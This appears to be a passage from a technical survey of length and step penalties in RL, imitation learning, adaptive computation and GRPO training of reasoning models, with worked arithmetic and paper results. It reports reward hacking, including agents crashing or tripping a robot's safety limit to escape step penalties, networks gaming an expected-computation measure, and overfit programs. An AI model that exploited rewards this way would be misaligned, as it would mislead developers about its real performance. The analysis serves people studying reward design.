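The bonus may have done some harm in shift-right, which moves the last value of a list to the front. The published program, `,[>,]<.,<<<<<.[>.]`, returns to the start of the list with five `<` commands, so it fails on lists of more than six values. The program `>,[>,]<.,<[<]>[.>].` works for any length because it leaves an empty cell before the list and steps back until it reaches that cell. It has 19 characters and the published program has 18, so the bonus favours the program that overfits, unless there is a shorter general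 one.

The run with the bonus did better on shift-left, the mirror image of that task. It produced `,>,[.,]<.>.`, which has 11 characters and works for a list of any length. In the earlier comparison, all 25 runs of priority queue training had passed the training tests for shift-left, but none had passed the held-out tests. The bonus may have helped, because a short program has less room for code that works only on the training tests. But there was only one run with the bonus, and it also tried 25 times as many programs and used different training settings.

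Better tests would have helped more than any change to the bonus. The published programs for cascade and shift-right would both have failed on a single list of seven values, and the one for remove-char would have failed on a single input with two 1s.

Leaving out the length term can also cause a problem, because programs may keep commands that do nothing useful. Liventsev, Härmä and Petković (2022), in *BF++*, used a similar training method and an extended version of BF to write programs that control simulated agents, with no reward for short code. In one task, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They examined the program `-..~+` for this task, where `~` flips the sign of the current cell. It averaged 91.39 points, above the 90 needed for the public leaderboard. The next observation overwrites the cell that the last two commands change, so removing them would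 shorten the program without changing how the car behaves. Liventsev and colleagues found many programs with unnecessary commands like these and suggest adding program length to the training loss.

### AlphaDev and tests that cover every case

Five years later, a much larger system succeeded with the same kind of reward. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind agent that writes sorting routines in assembly language, a processor's low-level instructions. Each routine sorts only a few values, but larger sorting functions call these routines repeatedly, so small savings add up.

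Mankowitz and colleagues set the task up as a single-player game in which each move adds one instruction to the program. The agent, AlphaDev, sees the program so far and the contents of memory after running it on a set of test inputs. Its reward combines the correctness of the outputs with either a penalty on the number of instructions or the measured running time. AlphaDev picks its moves by searching a tree of possible continuations, guided by a neural network that predicts which instructions are promising and how much reward they will lead to.

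When Mankowitz and colleagues penalised program length, AlphaDev matched or beat the best human routines they compared it with. The VarSort routines in the table sort any list up to the given size.

| Routine | AlphaDev, instructions | Human benchmark, instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 17 | 18 |
| Sort 4 | 28 | 28 |
| Sort 5 | 42 | 46 |
| VarSort3 | 21 | 33 |
| VarSort4 | 37 | 66 |
| VarSort5 | 63 | 115 |

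AlphaDev couldn't gain by overfitting on the fixed-size sorts, because the tests covered the whole task. Three values can appear in only 13 orders, counting ties. A routine that only compares and moves values treats 10, 20, 30 the same way as 1, 2, 3, so 13 tests are enough to show whether it sorts any three values correctly. The check also compared the full output with the correctly sorted list, so an empty list, which passed the test in the GenProg sorting story, would have failed.

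The number of orders grows quickly, to 4,683 for six values and 47,293 for seven. For these larger sorts, Mankowitz and colleagues proved that testing every sequence of 0s and 1s is enough, which takes only 64 tests for six values and 128 for seven. They extended a classic result about sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of compare-and-swap steps. Suppose such a network puts a larger value before a smaller one on some input. If every input value below a threshold between the two is replaced with 0 and every other value with 1, the network will put a 1 before a 0, because the replacement never reverses the order of two values. Any fault therefore shows up on at least one sequence of 0s and 1s.

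AlphaDev's fixed sorts suited a length penalty unusually well because the designers could check everything they cared about. The programs in cascade and shift-right had to handle lists of any length, which no small set of tests can cover as fully.

AlphaDev saved an instruction in part of the standard routine for sorting three values. The standard version computes the smallest output as min(A, B, C), but AlphaDev's version computes only min(A, B). An earlier step ensures that B is no larger than C, so the two expressions always give the same result and the routine did not need the comparison with C.

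Mankowitz and colleagues also searched by brute force for a shorter way to sort three values. The search covered about 10³² programs in just over three days, using rules to prune the possibilities, and they concluded that no program with fewer than 17 instructions exists. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023), a reply, claims in its title to improve on AlphaDev's routine. The two claims don't necessarily conflict, because AlphaDev used only a subset of the processor's instructions and followed extra rules, such as writing to each memory location only once. In the reply's speed test, AlphaDev's routine took about 6% longer than a simple alternative, with the test's own overhead subtracted. That figure comes from a single run and does not suggest that AlphaDev's routine sorts incorrectly.

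Mankowitz and colleagues wanted fast programs, and a shorter program isn't always faster. For the fixed sorts, the correlation between length and running time was at least 0.98, so a penalty on length was a good substitute for one on time. It was a poor substitute for the VarSort routines, which contain branches, points where the program can take different paths. The correlation was 0.65 for VarSort3, about zero for VarSort4 and −0.68 for VarSort5, where longer programs tended to be faster. Mankowitz and colleagues therefore measured running time directly for these routines. For a competitive programming problem, AlphaDev's fastest program had 29 instructions, compared with 13 in the human solution, because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions.

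Mankowitz and colleagues also tried a more traditional random search, which makes small changes to a program and usually keeps those that lower a combined penalty for errors and length. It failed to find the best routine for sorting exactly three, four or five values when it started from an empty program. They attribute these failures to poor exploration. When the search started from a correct and nearly optimal program, it matched AlphaDev on all three tasks and used less computation. A length term seems easier to work with once the search has a correct program to shorten.

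LLVM, a widely used set of programming tools, added the sort 3, sort 4 and sort 5 routines to its standard C++ library after review. In the library's benchmarks, the new code sorted lists of five values up to 70% faster and lists of more than 250,000 values about 1.7% faster. For sort 5, the developers used a 43-instruction version instead of the 42-instruction one because the longer version translated into more efficient C++.

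The tests of AlphaDev's programs were less complete outside sorting. Mankowitz and colleagues also trained AlphaDev to decode VarInt, a compact format for storing whole numbers, and its routine ran about three times as fast as the human one. They checked that the routine was correct on 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses. It could still fail on other numbers, whereas a three-value sort that passes on all 13 possible orders is correct for any three values.

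## Agents charged for every step they take

The systems in the previous section were penalized for the length of a program they wrote. An agent that drives a car, moves a robot or plays a game can instead receive a small negative reward at every step, because the designer wants it to finish the task quickly. But each attempt, or episode, can also end in failure, which stops the penalties just as success does.

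### What the end of an episode is worth

Many reinforcement learning methods estimate the value of each state, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. After every step, the learner moves its estimate for the current state towards

r + γV(s′)

Here r is the reward for the step, V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state, and γ, a number slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. When an episode ends, the agent does not experience what would have come next, so the usual rule sets V(s′) to zero. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on learned driving, states this rule for collisions. The target becomes r alone, so the estimate leaves out everything after the crash.

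Kobayashi (2023) points out in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* that assigning terminal states a value of zero is neutral only if rewards average about zero. An agent that receives a constant reward r forever collects a discounted total of r/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of −0.1 per step adds up to −10, so any ending worth zero is better than continuing. A reward of +0.1 per step adds up to +10, so the agent does better to keep going than to finish.

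A constant reward per step matters because the agent's choices affect how long the episode lasts. If every episode had the same length, the reward would add the same amount to every total and would not change which behavior scores best.

When rewards vary from step to step, whether the best policy ends the episode depends on the total reward of the best available loop through the states. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies rewards learned from human preferences. If any loop earns a positive total, the best policy never ends the episode, because it can repeat that loop forever. If every loop loses reward, the best policy always ends the episode. Across 1,080 training runs, this rule was a good predictor of which of two learning methods would do better.

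### When crashing earns more than trying

Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p and then earns G. It takes T steps on average, and each step costs c. Ignoring the discount, the attempt is worth pG − cT. If the agent crashes after k steps instead, it pays F for the crash and gets −F − ck. Crashing earns more when

c(T − k) > pG + F

This is the threshold from the first section, with a chance of success and a cost of failure put in.

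If an honest attempt takes T = 20 steps, with a penalty of c = 0.1 per step, and has a probability p = 0.05 of earning the goal reward G = 10, its expected return is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. If crashing takes one step and carries a penalty of F = 1, its return is −1.1, so the agent should crash. The designer may have thought the crash penalty was large enough to deter this, since it is ten times the step penalty.

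Crashing is still a poor policy under the designer's reward, since an agent that succeeded 90% of the time in the same 20 steps would earn 7 on average. With these numbers, trying to reach the goal is better than crashing once the chance of success passes 9%. But an agent that has learned to crash rarely reaches the goal, so it gets little practice that would raise its chances.

One remedy is to make the failure penalty, F, larger than the total penalty for continuing. In the example, F has to exceed 1.4, or 1.9 for an agent that never succeeds. If episodes have no time limit and the discount is 0.99, an agent that continues forever without succeeding accumulates a discounted penalty of 10, so F should be about 10. If F is much larger, an agent that can stay safe by keeping still may do that instead.

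Another remedy is to phase in the charge. While c = 0, the same beginner has an expected return of 0.5 from trying and −1 from crashing, so it keeps practising. If its chance of success has reached 50% by the time the full charge of 0.1 applies, trying is worth 3 and crashing is worth −1.1. On tasks where the chance of success never rises much, phasing in the charge only delays the problem.

In a widely told story, researchers built a game in which a wolf was meant to eat as many sheep as possible, but after many rounds of training it learned to kill itself by running into a rock. In the usual telling, it did this to escape a penalty for taking too long. *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, which translates Chinese writing on AI, describes how the story went viral on the Chinese web. This account is second-hand, so the story is best treated as an anecdote.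 The arithmetic above shows that the penalty explanation is plausible but doesn't confirm it.

Time penalties can also work as intended. Abmarl's *Emergent Collaborative and Competitive Behavior*, part of the simulation library's documentation, describes several foragers that collect resources on a map. Each one receives a small penalty for taking too long, so all of them gain when the group finishes sooner. According to the documentation, this penalty encourages the foragers to spread out and collaborate. A comparison with the penalty removed would be stronger evidence, but the incentive makes sense.

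### A pendulum that does better by falling

Kobayashi tested the effect of the reward's sign directly. In one simulated task, a cart balances two poles, one hinged on top of the other, and the episode ends when they fall. The original reward is positive, at most 10 per step. For a second version, Kobayashi changed only the reward, subtracting 10 at every step to make it negative.

He compared three ways of handling the end of an episode, using two learning algorithms based on PPO and SAC. The table gives the average score over 12 training runs, measured with the original reward.

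| Assumed value after the end | PPO-based, positive rewards | PPO-based, negative rewards | SAC-based, positive rewards | SAC-based, negative rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5,501 | 36 | 8,662 | 36 |
| The network's own estimate | 1,031 | 61 | 9,357 | 6,443 |
| Deliberately below that estimate | 8,003 | 6,020 | 9,358 | 8,132 |

The poles fell after about four steps, since the score was 36 and each step earns at most 10. The agent may have solved the problem it was given. After the subtraction, falling within four steps loses about 4 points, while a run that scores 9,358 over the task's limit of 1,000 steps loses about 640. Discounting shrinks the second loss, but it is still the larger one. Kobayashi instead describes the result as a failure of learning, in which the agent overvalues the end and repeats the same mistake.

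Kobayashi also writes that, in theory, adding a constant to every reward should leave the best policy unchanged, citing the result by Ng and colleagues described in the first section. That is true only if the constant still applies after the episode ends. The agent would then keep losing 10 points per step forever after the pole fell, a discounted total of about 1,000 at a discount factor of 0.99, which would make falling far worse than balancing.

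A designer can use the same calculation to set explicit values for terminal states. If each step carries a penalty of c, the designer can give failure the value −c/(1 − γ), the total penalty for continuing forever, and leave success at zero. The agent then can't reduce its total penalty by failing early, but it still gains by succeeding early. Giving success the same negative value would remove most of the incentive to finish quickly, because the total penalty would be the same however long the episode lasted.

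Kobayashi's own remedy needs no such calculation. It takes the network's estimate of the next state's value and subtracts a non-negative correction. The correction shrinks when the agent seems to have reached a steady state, since an episode that ends there is less likely to have ended in failure. As the table shows, this worked on the pendulum with both signs and both algorithms. Results on tasks with sparse rewards were mixed, and Kobayashi suggests the method sometimes explores too much or too little.

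He then tried the three methods on a real robot, a chain of five joints hanging from a bar, which had to swing as widely as possible with all its joints moving together. The reward was always negative. To protect the motors, he ended the episode as a failure if any motor's current exceeded 1 ampere. When the end of an episode was valued at zero, the robot learned to reach that failure as fast as possible. When the learner used the network's own estimate of that value, the robot kept drawing too much current, because the reward contained no information about why the episodes were ending. Only the deliberately low estimate produced the synchronised swing, and it also kept the current down. The test was small, with three training runs per method, but it shows that a robot can learn to trigger a safety limit as the quickest way to escape step penalties.

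### Imitation learners that quit or linger

Researchers had found the same bias a few years earlier in imitation learning, where an agent learns from recordings of an expert instead of a reward the designer wrote. In the adversarial form of this method, a second network, called the discriminator, estimates the probability D that each action came from the expert. The agent's reward increases with D.

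The two common reward formulas were −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the choice of formula biases the agent toward longer or shorter episodes, regardless of what the expert did.

They showed this with a three-state task. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. Under the positive formula, a fully trained discriminator gives about 0.3 for moving from 1 to 2, about 0.48 for moving to the goal and roughly zero for going back. With a discount of 0.99, the expert's route earns about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06, so the agent earns more for going back and forth than for copying the expert perfectly.

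Kostrikov and colleagues also replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that gave D = 0.5 for every action. With the positive formula, the agent then received the same reward at every step. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score. It had seen no demonstrations, so its score came entirely from the incentive to keep the episode going.

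The same positive formula failed on two tasks in which a simulated robot arm had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. The agent did not learn to copy the expert even with 600 human demonstrations. A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can take either sign, but Kostrikov and colleagues found that it tends to be negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily tell the agent from the expert. Agents then often learned to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

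Their remedy is to add an extra state that the agent enters after the last step and never leaves. The discriminator learns a reward for this state from both the expert's episodes and the agent's own. If experts finish quickly, being in this state looks like expert behaviour and earns a high reward. With this change, the robot arm learned both tasks quickly.

Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) turned the problem into two diagnostic tests in *DERAIL*. Each test has three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. In one test every step earns +1, so the agent should stay, and in the other every step earns −1, so it should leave. They ran three implementations of the same adversarial imitation method. Two matched the expert when staying was right but did worse than random when leaving was right. The third succeeded when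 leaving was right and failed when staying was right. A researcher who tested only one of these implementations on only one kind of task could easily credit the imitation method for a result caused by the bias.

An episode can also end in several ways, only one of which is success. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested such cases in small grid worlds. In GoToDoor, opening any of four coloured doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts. In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door before the blue one, but opening the blue one ends the episode either way. In DistShift, the agent has to cross a room without touching lava, and touching it also ends the episode. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent succeeded.

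| Reward for each step | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant negative, no demonstrations | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned, always positive | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Learned, always negative | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Learned value for the end state (Kostrikov and colleagues) | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Learned, either sign | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With a constant penalty for every step, the agent in GoToDoor went to the nearest door. The paper reports a success rate of 25% in its text but 38% in its table. The 25% figure is about what one would expect if the nearest door is red one time in four. In RedBlueDoors the agent never succeeded, because opening the blue door straight away is quicker.

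The remedy from Kostrikov and colleagues did badly in GoToDoor, and Jena and colleagues offer a plausible reason. The remedy uses the same end state however an episode ends, so if the expert's episodes make that state valuable, the agent can collect the value at any door.

A penalty on every step does less harm when it also carries information about what the expert would do. With the learned negative reward, which never rises above zero, the agent still opened the red door 93% of the time. Jena and colleagues prefer the reward that can take either sign, which scored highest in all three tasks. Each figure comes from 60 episodes across three training runs, so this reward's lead in GoToDoor is about two episodes. Kostrikov and colleagues had criticised the same formula for causing episodes to end early. Their concern was with tasks that reward survival, while Jena and colleagues tested only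 tasks with a goal, so both findings may be right.

Later work has found that ending an episode can change an agent's behaviour even when no reward is attached to the ending. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) starts with an existing policy and trains it further so that an expert has to stop it less often. When the expert's stop ended the episode, the policy learned to avoid stops above all else, and its success rate collapsed. This happened even when the researchers set the extra reward for interventions to zero throughout. The policy could earn no more reward once the episode ended, so the ending acted as a large penalty.

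The fix treated each stop as a truncation, in which the episode ends but the learner still uses the estimated value of the next state. This makes sense when a person or a time limit interrupts a task that could have continued. It is riskier when the episode ends in a crash, because the agent never sees what happens after a crash and its estimate may be badly wrong. Kobayashi's robot repeated its failures under a rule like this.

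### Robots that save energy by keeping still

A designer may penalize a walking robot for the energy it uses instead of the time it takes. The robot can then keep its penalty low by standing still, without ending the episode.

Suppose a simulated robot earns 1 point per metre and loses 0.01 points per joule of energy it uses. A good gait covers 5 metres for 200 joules and earns 3 points. Clumsy early steps cover half a metre for 100 joules and lose half a point. Standing still earns roughly zero. A robot that learns by small changes has to pass through the clumsy steps to reach the good gait, and those steps score worse than not moving. Standing still is therefore a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves.

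In Hopper, a robot can get a lot of reward without going far. The standard version of the task gives it 1 point per step for staying up, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for motor effort. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps, so a robot that stayed upright for a whole episode and went nowhere would score about 1,000. The agent with the untrained discriminator also scored about 1,000. A learner could settle at this level if moving forward meant a serious risk of falling, but the score alone doesn't show how this agent moved.

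Some remedies for early quitting don't work on a robot that stands still. Giving the end state an explicit value has no effect, because the robot never ends the episode. A larger penalty for falling makes things worse, because it makes each attempted step riskier without making standing still any less attractive. Lowering the energy penalty helps. At 0.004 points per joule, the clumsy steps in the example earn 0.1 points, so the robot has a reason to start moving. The designer can raise the penalty once the robot walks well. It may then work as intended, because the robot can reduce the penalty by using less energy to walk and would lose most of its reward by stopping.

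Liang, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a schedule of this kind for a grasping robot, with a smoothness requirement instead of an energy penalty. Because a high success rate and smooth movements are hard to achieve together, their training makes the grasping task harder and the smoothness requirement stricter at the same time, with rewards that change from stage to stage.

### Networks charged for internal computation

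A step can also be a round of computation inside a network. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) describes a network that controls how many times it processes an input before answering, with a penalty for each round. The network learned from examples with known answers, not by reinforcement learning, but the penalty works in much the same way. Every input gets at least one round, so the penalty can't lead the network to skip computation entirely.

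After each round, the network produces a number between 0 and 1, called its halting value. It stops when these values add up to at least 0.99. If they are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the network stops after three rounds. Its answer is a weighted average of the three rounds' outputs, with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, where the last weight is whatever remains to make the total 1. Training minimises

L + τ(N + R)

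where L is the error in the answer, N is the number of rounds, R is the last weight and τ is the price. In this example the network pays for 3.2 rounds. Without any charge, Graves explains, a network tends to keep computing for as long as it can.

Graves also describes a version that failed because it penalized the expected number of rounds, treating each halting value as the probability of stopping at that round. Networks learned to set the first value just below the threshold, keep the following ones at zero and then stop much later with a high value. Suppose the first value is 0.98, the next eight are 0 and the tenth is 1. The expected number of rounds is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18, but the network computes all ten. The tenth output gets a weight of only 0.02, but the networks made their final outputs so much larger than the first ones that the last round still dominated the weighted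 average.

Graves called this cheating. It is a clear case of distorting the measurement by exploiting the gap between the expected and the actual number of rounds, and it arose in ordinary training without requiring a large or capable system. Under the N + R formula, the same behaviour counts as 10.02 rounds.

Graves trained 20 networks at each of many step penalties between 0.0001 and 1. One task was a larger version of the parity problem from the genetic programming experiments, with up to 64 ones and minus ones in each list. Networks without extra computation steps got almost 40% wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. Networks with the extra steps had an average error under 5% at penalties of 0.03 and below. When the penalty was too high, the networks used about the same amount of computation on easy and hard inputs, and their errors rose sharply on the hard ones.

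On a task that required applying a series of logical operations, networks with step penalties of up to 0.01 made almost no errors. With high penalties, the networks used only one step per input and did no better than ordinary networks, which failed on about 20% of sequences. They resemble an agent that gives up, except that they still produce an answer and get the easier cases right.

When the penalty for each step was low, some networks used more than ten rounds of computation to evaluate a single logical operation. On a sorting task, the best networks cut the error from about 12% to 6% but used roughly nine times as much computation as networks without the extra rounds.

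On the addition task, by contrast, every time penalty Graves tried gave a perfect solution, and higher penalties led to it with fewer training examples. The networks that used the fewest rounds needed about one more for each extra digit, as an efficient method of long addition requires. The penalty worked as intended across the whole range, whereas on the logic task it had to stay below a threshold that Graves could find only by trying many values.

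*PonderNet* (2021), a later method for the same problem, lists this sensitivity to the size of the compute penalty as a weakness of Graves's design. It adds that the training signal for the penalty is biased because it passes only through the last round. Graves had acknowledged the sensitivity himself and suggested that a designer could choose the penalty on better grounds if computation and errors had a common unit, such as money.

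## Language models whose answers collapse when reasoning tokens are penalised

A reasoning model writes its trace one token at a time, so each token makes an answer slower and more expensive. Liu and colleagues timed a 7-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest. After they trained it with a length limit, its time per answer fell from about 93 seconds to about 24. Before that training, the model's wrong answers averaged 736 steps and its correct ones 245. It got slightly over half of its answers right, so about 70% of its steps were in wrong answers. A developer who wants to save tokens therefore has good reason to penalise length in wrong answers as well as right ones.

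Under some training methods, a length penalty can lead to length collapse, in which outputs shrink to almost nothing and accuracy falls. Researchers disagree about how much of the collapse is due to the penalty and how much to the training method.

### How GRPO turns rewards into advantages

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of attempts, often 16, and gives each one a reward r. It then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

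A = (r − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the change is larger when the advantage is further from zero. Suppose one of four attempts is right and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group has no effect on the model.

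A length penalty on wrong answers changes what happens when every answer in the group is wrong. The table shows four wrong answers to the same problem under two penalties, one 100 times as large as the other.

| Length in tokens | Reward at 0.001 per token | Reward at 0.00001 per token | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.1 | −0.001 | +1.27 |
| 400 | −0.4 | −0.004 | +0.54 |
| 800 | −0.8 | −0.008 | −0.42 |
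| 1,200 | −1.2 | −0.012 | −1.39 |

The smaller penalty makes the differences between the rewards a hundred times smaller, but it shrinks the standard deviation by the same factor, so the advantages don't change. Any penalty on wrong answers, however small, therefore rewards the shortest failure almost as strongly as a mixed group rewards a right answer. (Many implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, so an extremely small penalty does eventually lose its effect.)

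The size of the penalty still matters in a mixed group. If the 1,200-token answer is right and earns 1, and the three wrong answers lose 0.0001 per token, the wrong answers' advantages are −0.50, −0.57 and −0.66. The gap in advantage between the shortest and longest wrong answers is about 0.16, and a penalty ten times smaller would cut it to about 0.016. In the all-wrong group, the gap between the shortest and longest answers is 2.65 at any penalty.

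If the length penalty applies only to correct answers, all four wrong answers earn 0 and the group gives no training signal. The correctness reward can still cancel out when all four answers are right. Four correct answers with these lengths would get the advantages in the table, so training would make the 1,200-token solution less likely even though it is correct. This case is less dangerous because the short answers training favours are also correct, though some may be lucky guesses.

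All-wrong groups come mostly from problems the model rarely solves. If each of 16 attempts has a 70% chance of success, they almost never all fail. At 20% they all fail about 3% of the time, and at 5% about 44% of the time. A collapse could therefore reinforce itself, because lower accuracy produces more all-wrong groups, which push the model towards still shorter answers.

### Four settings for the penalty on wrong answers

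In June 2026, Lee and colleagues published a direct test of length penalties on wrong answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a reasoning model, on about 15,000 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts per group. A correct answer earned 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.3 for a short reasoning trace. They varied only β, the weight of the length penalty on wrong answers, using values of 0, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10.

A run counted as collapsed if, on the 500-problem test MATH-500, its reasoning traces averaged fewer than 500 tokens and its accuracy stayed at least 5% below its peak for 200 or more training steps. The table gives accuracy and the average number of tokens in the trace and final answer combined. Before training, the model scored 88.8% and averaged 5,553 tokens.

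| Run | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0, one run | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 84.4%, 2,255 |
| β = 0, another run | 87.8%, 2,778 | 67.8%, 970 | 59.6%, 591 |
| β = 0.01 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 65.8%, 901 |
| β = 0.05 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 62.8%, 832 | 61.8%, 991 |
| β = 0.10 | 86.8%, 3,874 | 82.8%, 1,812 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

All three runs with a penalty on wrong answers collapsed, as did one of the two runs without it (β = 0). Lee and colleagues conclude that removing this penalty is necessary but not sufficient for stable training. Five runs are weak evidence that removing it is necessary. Only one run avoided collapse, and if the penalty made no difference, there would still be a 40% chance that this run was one of the two without it.

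The surviving run lost accuracy on harder tests. Its accuracy fell during training from 55.3% to 33.2% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, and from 30% to 10% on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The run still counted as surviving because collapse was defined using MATH-500 alone.

At step 400, all five runs had cut their output by between 16% and 50% and lost at most two percentage points of accuracy, so a developer who stopped there would have had no reason to suspect a problem with the reward.

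The printed reward formula also contradicts the paper's text and proof. Lee and colleagues give the reward for a wrong answer as −β(1 − ℓ/L), where ℓ is the length of the trace and L is the limit of 8,192 tokens. An empty trace therefore gets −β and a full-length trace gets 0, which favours long wrong answers, while the text and proof describe the opposite. If the formula is a misprint, the experiment tested what they say it did. If the code followed the formula, the β runs show that collapse can happen even when the reward favours long wrong answers, and the bonus for short correct answers becomes the more likely cause. The run with the largest β took longest to collapse, which fits this second reading, but with one run per setting that could easily be chance.

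Lee and colleagues also tested other reward designs. They report that all eight methods with a continuous length signal on wrong answers collapsed, as did one of the other six. These counts total 14, although they describe 11 configurations. Their classification is also hard to reconcile with the formulas they list. In their version of GRPO-LEAD, every wrong answer earns −1 whatever its length, so a group of all wrong answers gives no signal, yet that run fell to 55.8% accuracy and 1,005 tokens. ReCut, another published method, gives a wrong answer −1 divided by its length, which favours longer failures, and it collapsed too. The uniform penalty that caused the collapse in the first section is the clearest example of the kind they describe.

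As printed, the reward in every collapsed run favours shorter correct answers, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the β = 0 run had the same reward and did not collapse. The experiment supports a warning against penalising wrong answers under GRPO, but it does not isolate that penalty as the cause. It also covers only one small model, trained on mathematics by adjusting a small set of added weights. Each run took about 48 hours of GPU time, which limited how many Lee and colleagues could repeat.

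### Constant pressure or sudden explosions

Lee and colleagues' explanation is close to the worked example above. They describe a steady pressure in mixed groups, where each extra token slightly lowers a wrong answer's advantage, and a much stronger effect in all-wrong groups, where dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the penalty.

They also argue that advantages in an all-wrong group approach infinity as the answers get closer in length. Their own equation for a group of two contradicts this, because it gives an advantage of 1 or −1 however close the lengths are. In a group of 16, no advantage can exceed about 3.9. They get infinity in the proof by holding the difference between two lengths fixed while the standard deviation shrinks to zero, but the difference has to shrink with the standard deviation.

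The actual effect is less dramatic but still harmful. Four wrong answers of 100, 101, 102 and 103 tokens get advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, about the same as if their lengths differed by hundreds of tokens. The pressure to shorten does not weaken as the answers become closer in length.

Lee and colleagues found that penalties with a single threshold stayed stable, and they attribute this to the lack of a gradient with respect to length. But GRPO only compares the rewards of different attempts and doesn't differentiate the reward, so a simpler explanation is that all wrong answers on the same side of the threshold get the same reward. Once every attempt is below the threshold, the penalty no longer favours shorter ones.

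They suggest that the collapse at β = 0 occurs because correct answers can become so compressed that the same normalisation problem arises among them. Their remedy, ACOER, gives a length bonus only to correct answers and starts with a weight of 0.02 instead of 0.3. It raises the weight by 2% at a time while accuracy holds and cuts it by 5% after accuracy drops. It also measures length against a moving budget, set at 85% of the recent average for correct answers and never below 512 tokens. After 1,200 steps, the model scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with 62% fewer tokens, although accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

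A high share of groups in which every reward is the same is a warning sign of collapse. In collapsing runs, this share passed 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell, while in stable runs it stayed below 35%.

*Think Dense, Not Long* gives a different explanation for why length penalties fail when they apply only to correct answers. Wrong answers earn 0 and pull down the group's mean reward, so the length of each correct answer is in effect compared with a baseline that is too low. For example, if two of four answers are correct, at 800 and 1,200 tokens, their average length is 1,000 tokens. But the formula compares each with 500, because it counts the two wrong answers as zero.

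The algebra is correct, but the zero rewards also raise the advantage of every correct answer. At a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the four rewards are 0.92, 0.88, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.45, so training still favours both correct answers. A long correct answer is more likely to fall below the mean when most of the other answers in its group are also correct.

The results in *Think Dense, Not Long* seem to fit this reading. The paper trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models with a linear length penalty. DeepScaleR's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and its average output there dropped from 1,700 tokens to 224. It lost only 3.6 points on the much harder AIME problems. The other model lost 5.1 points on GSM8K and gained 1.4 on AIME. If the main damage came from cutting reasoning that hard problems need, both models should have lost more on AIME than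 on GSM8K. On easy problems, whole groups of answers are often correct, and a small penalty then has the same effect as a large one.

Their remedy compares the lengths of correct answers only with each other, weakens the penalty on problems with few correct answers, and doesn't divide the combined reward by the group's standard deviation. With these changes, DeepScaleR kept its 86.9% accuracy on GSM8K with 672 tokens.

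### Blaming the optimiser

DLER, the hard-cap method from the first section, dates from October 2025. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME fell throughout training with ordinary GRPO and a 4,000-token cap. Liu and colleagues traced the drop to three faults in the optimiser and kept the cap.

One problem is noisy advantages. A length cap gives zero reward to many attempts that might have succeeded, and a tighter cap made the advantages vary more. Liu and colleagues still subtracted each group's mean reward but divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch of 512 prompts instead of the group's. Accuracy then began to recover after about 100 steps, and the model did around 3% better than with GRPO at a similar length.

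Another fault comes from clipping, a rule that stops a token from influencing an update once its probability has changed by more than a set proportion. Rare tokens reach this limit quickly, because a rise from 1% to 1.3% is a 30% increase. Only about 1% of tokens were clipped, but they included "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. As a result, the model's choices narrowed. Liu and colleagues raised the upper limit so that these tokens could become more likely.

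The remaining fault is that many prompts gave no training signal because all 16 attempts received the same score. At the start, nearly half the prompts had attempts that all scored 0, mostly because they ran past the cap. Later, about 40% had attempts that all scored 1. As a result, the model's outputs settled at about 2,000 tokens even though it was allowed 4,000. Liu and colleagues discarded these prompts and sampled others until the batch was full. With this change, outputs shortened quickly and then grew again to use more of the allowance.

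With all three changes, the 7-billion-parameter model's average output across five mathematics tests fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and its accuracy rose on every test, by 0.2 to 4.1 points. Shorter traces can still have drawbacks other than lower accuracy, which the next section explains.

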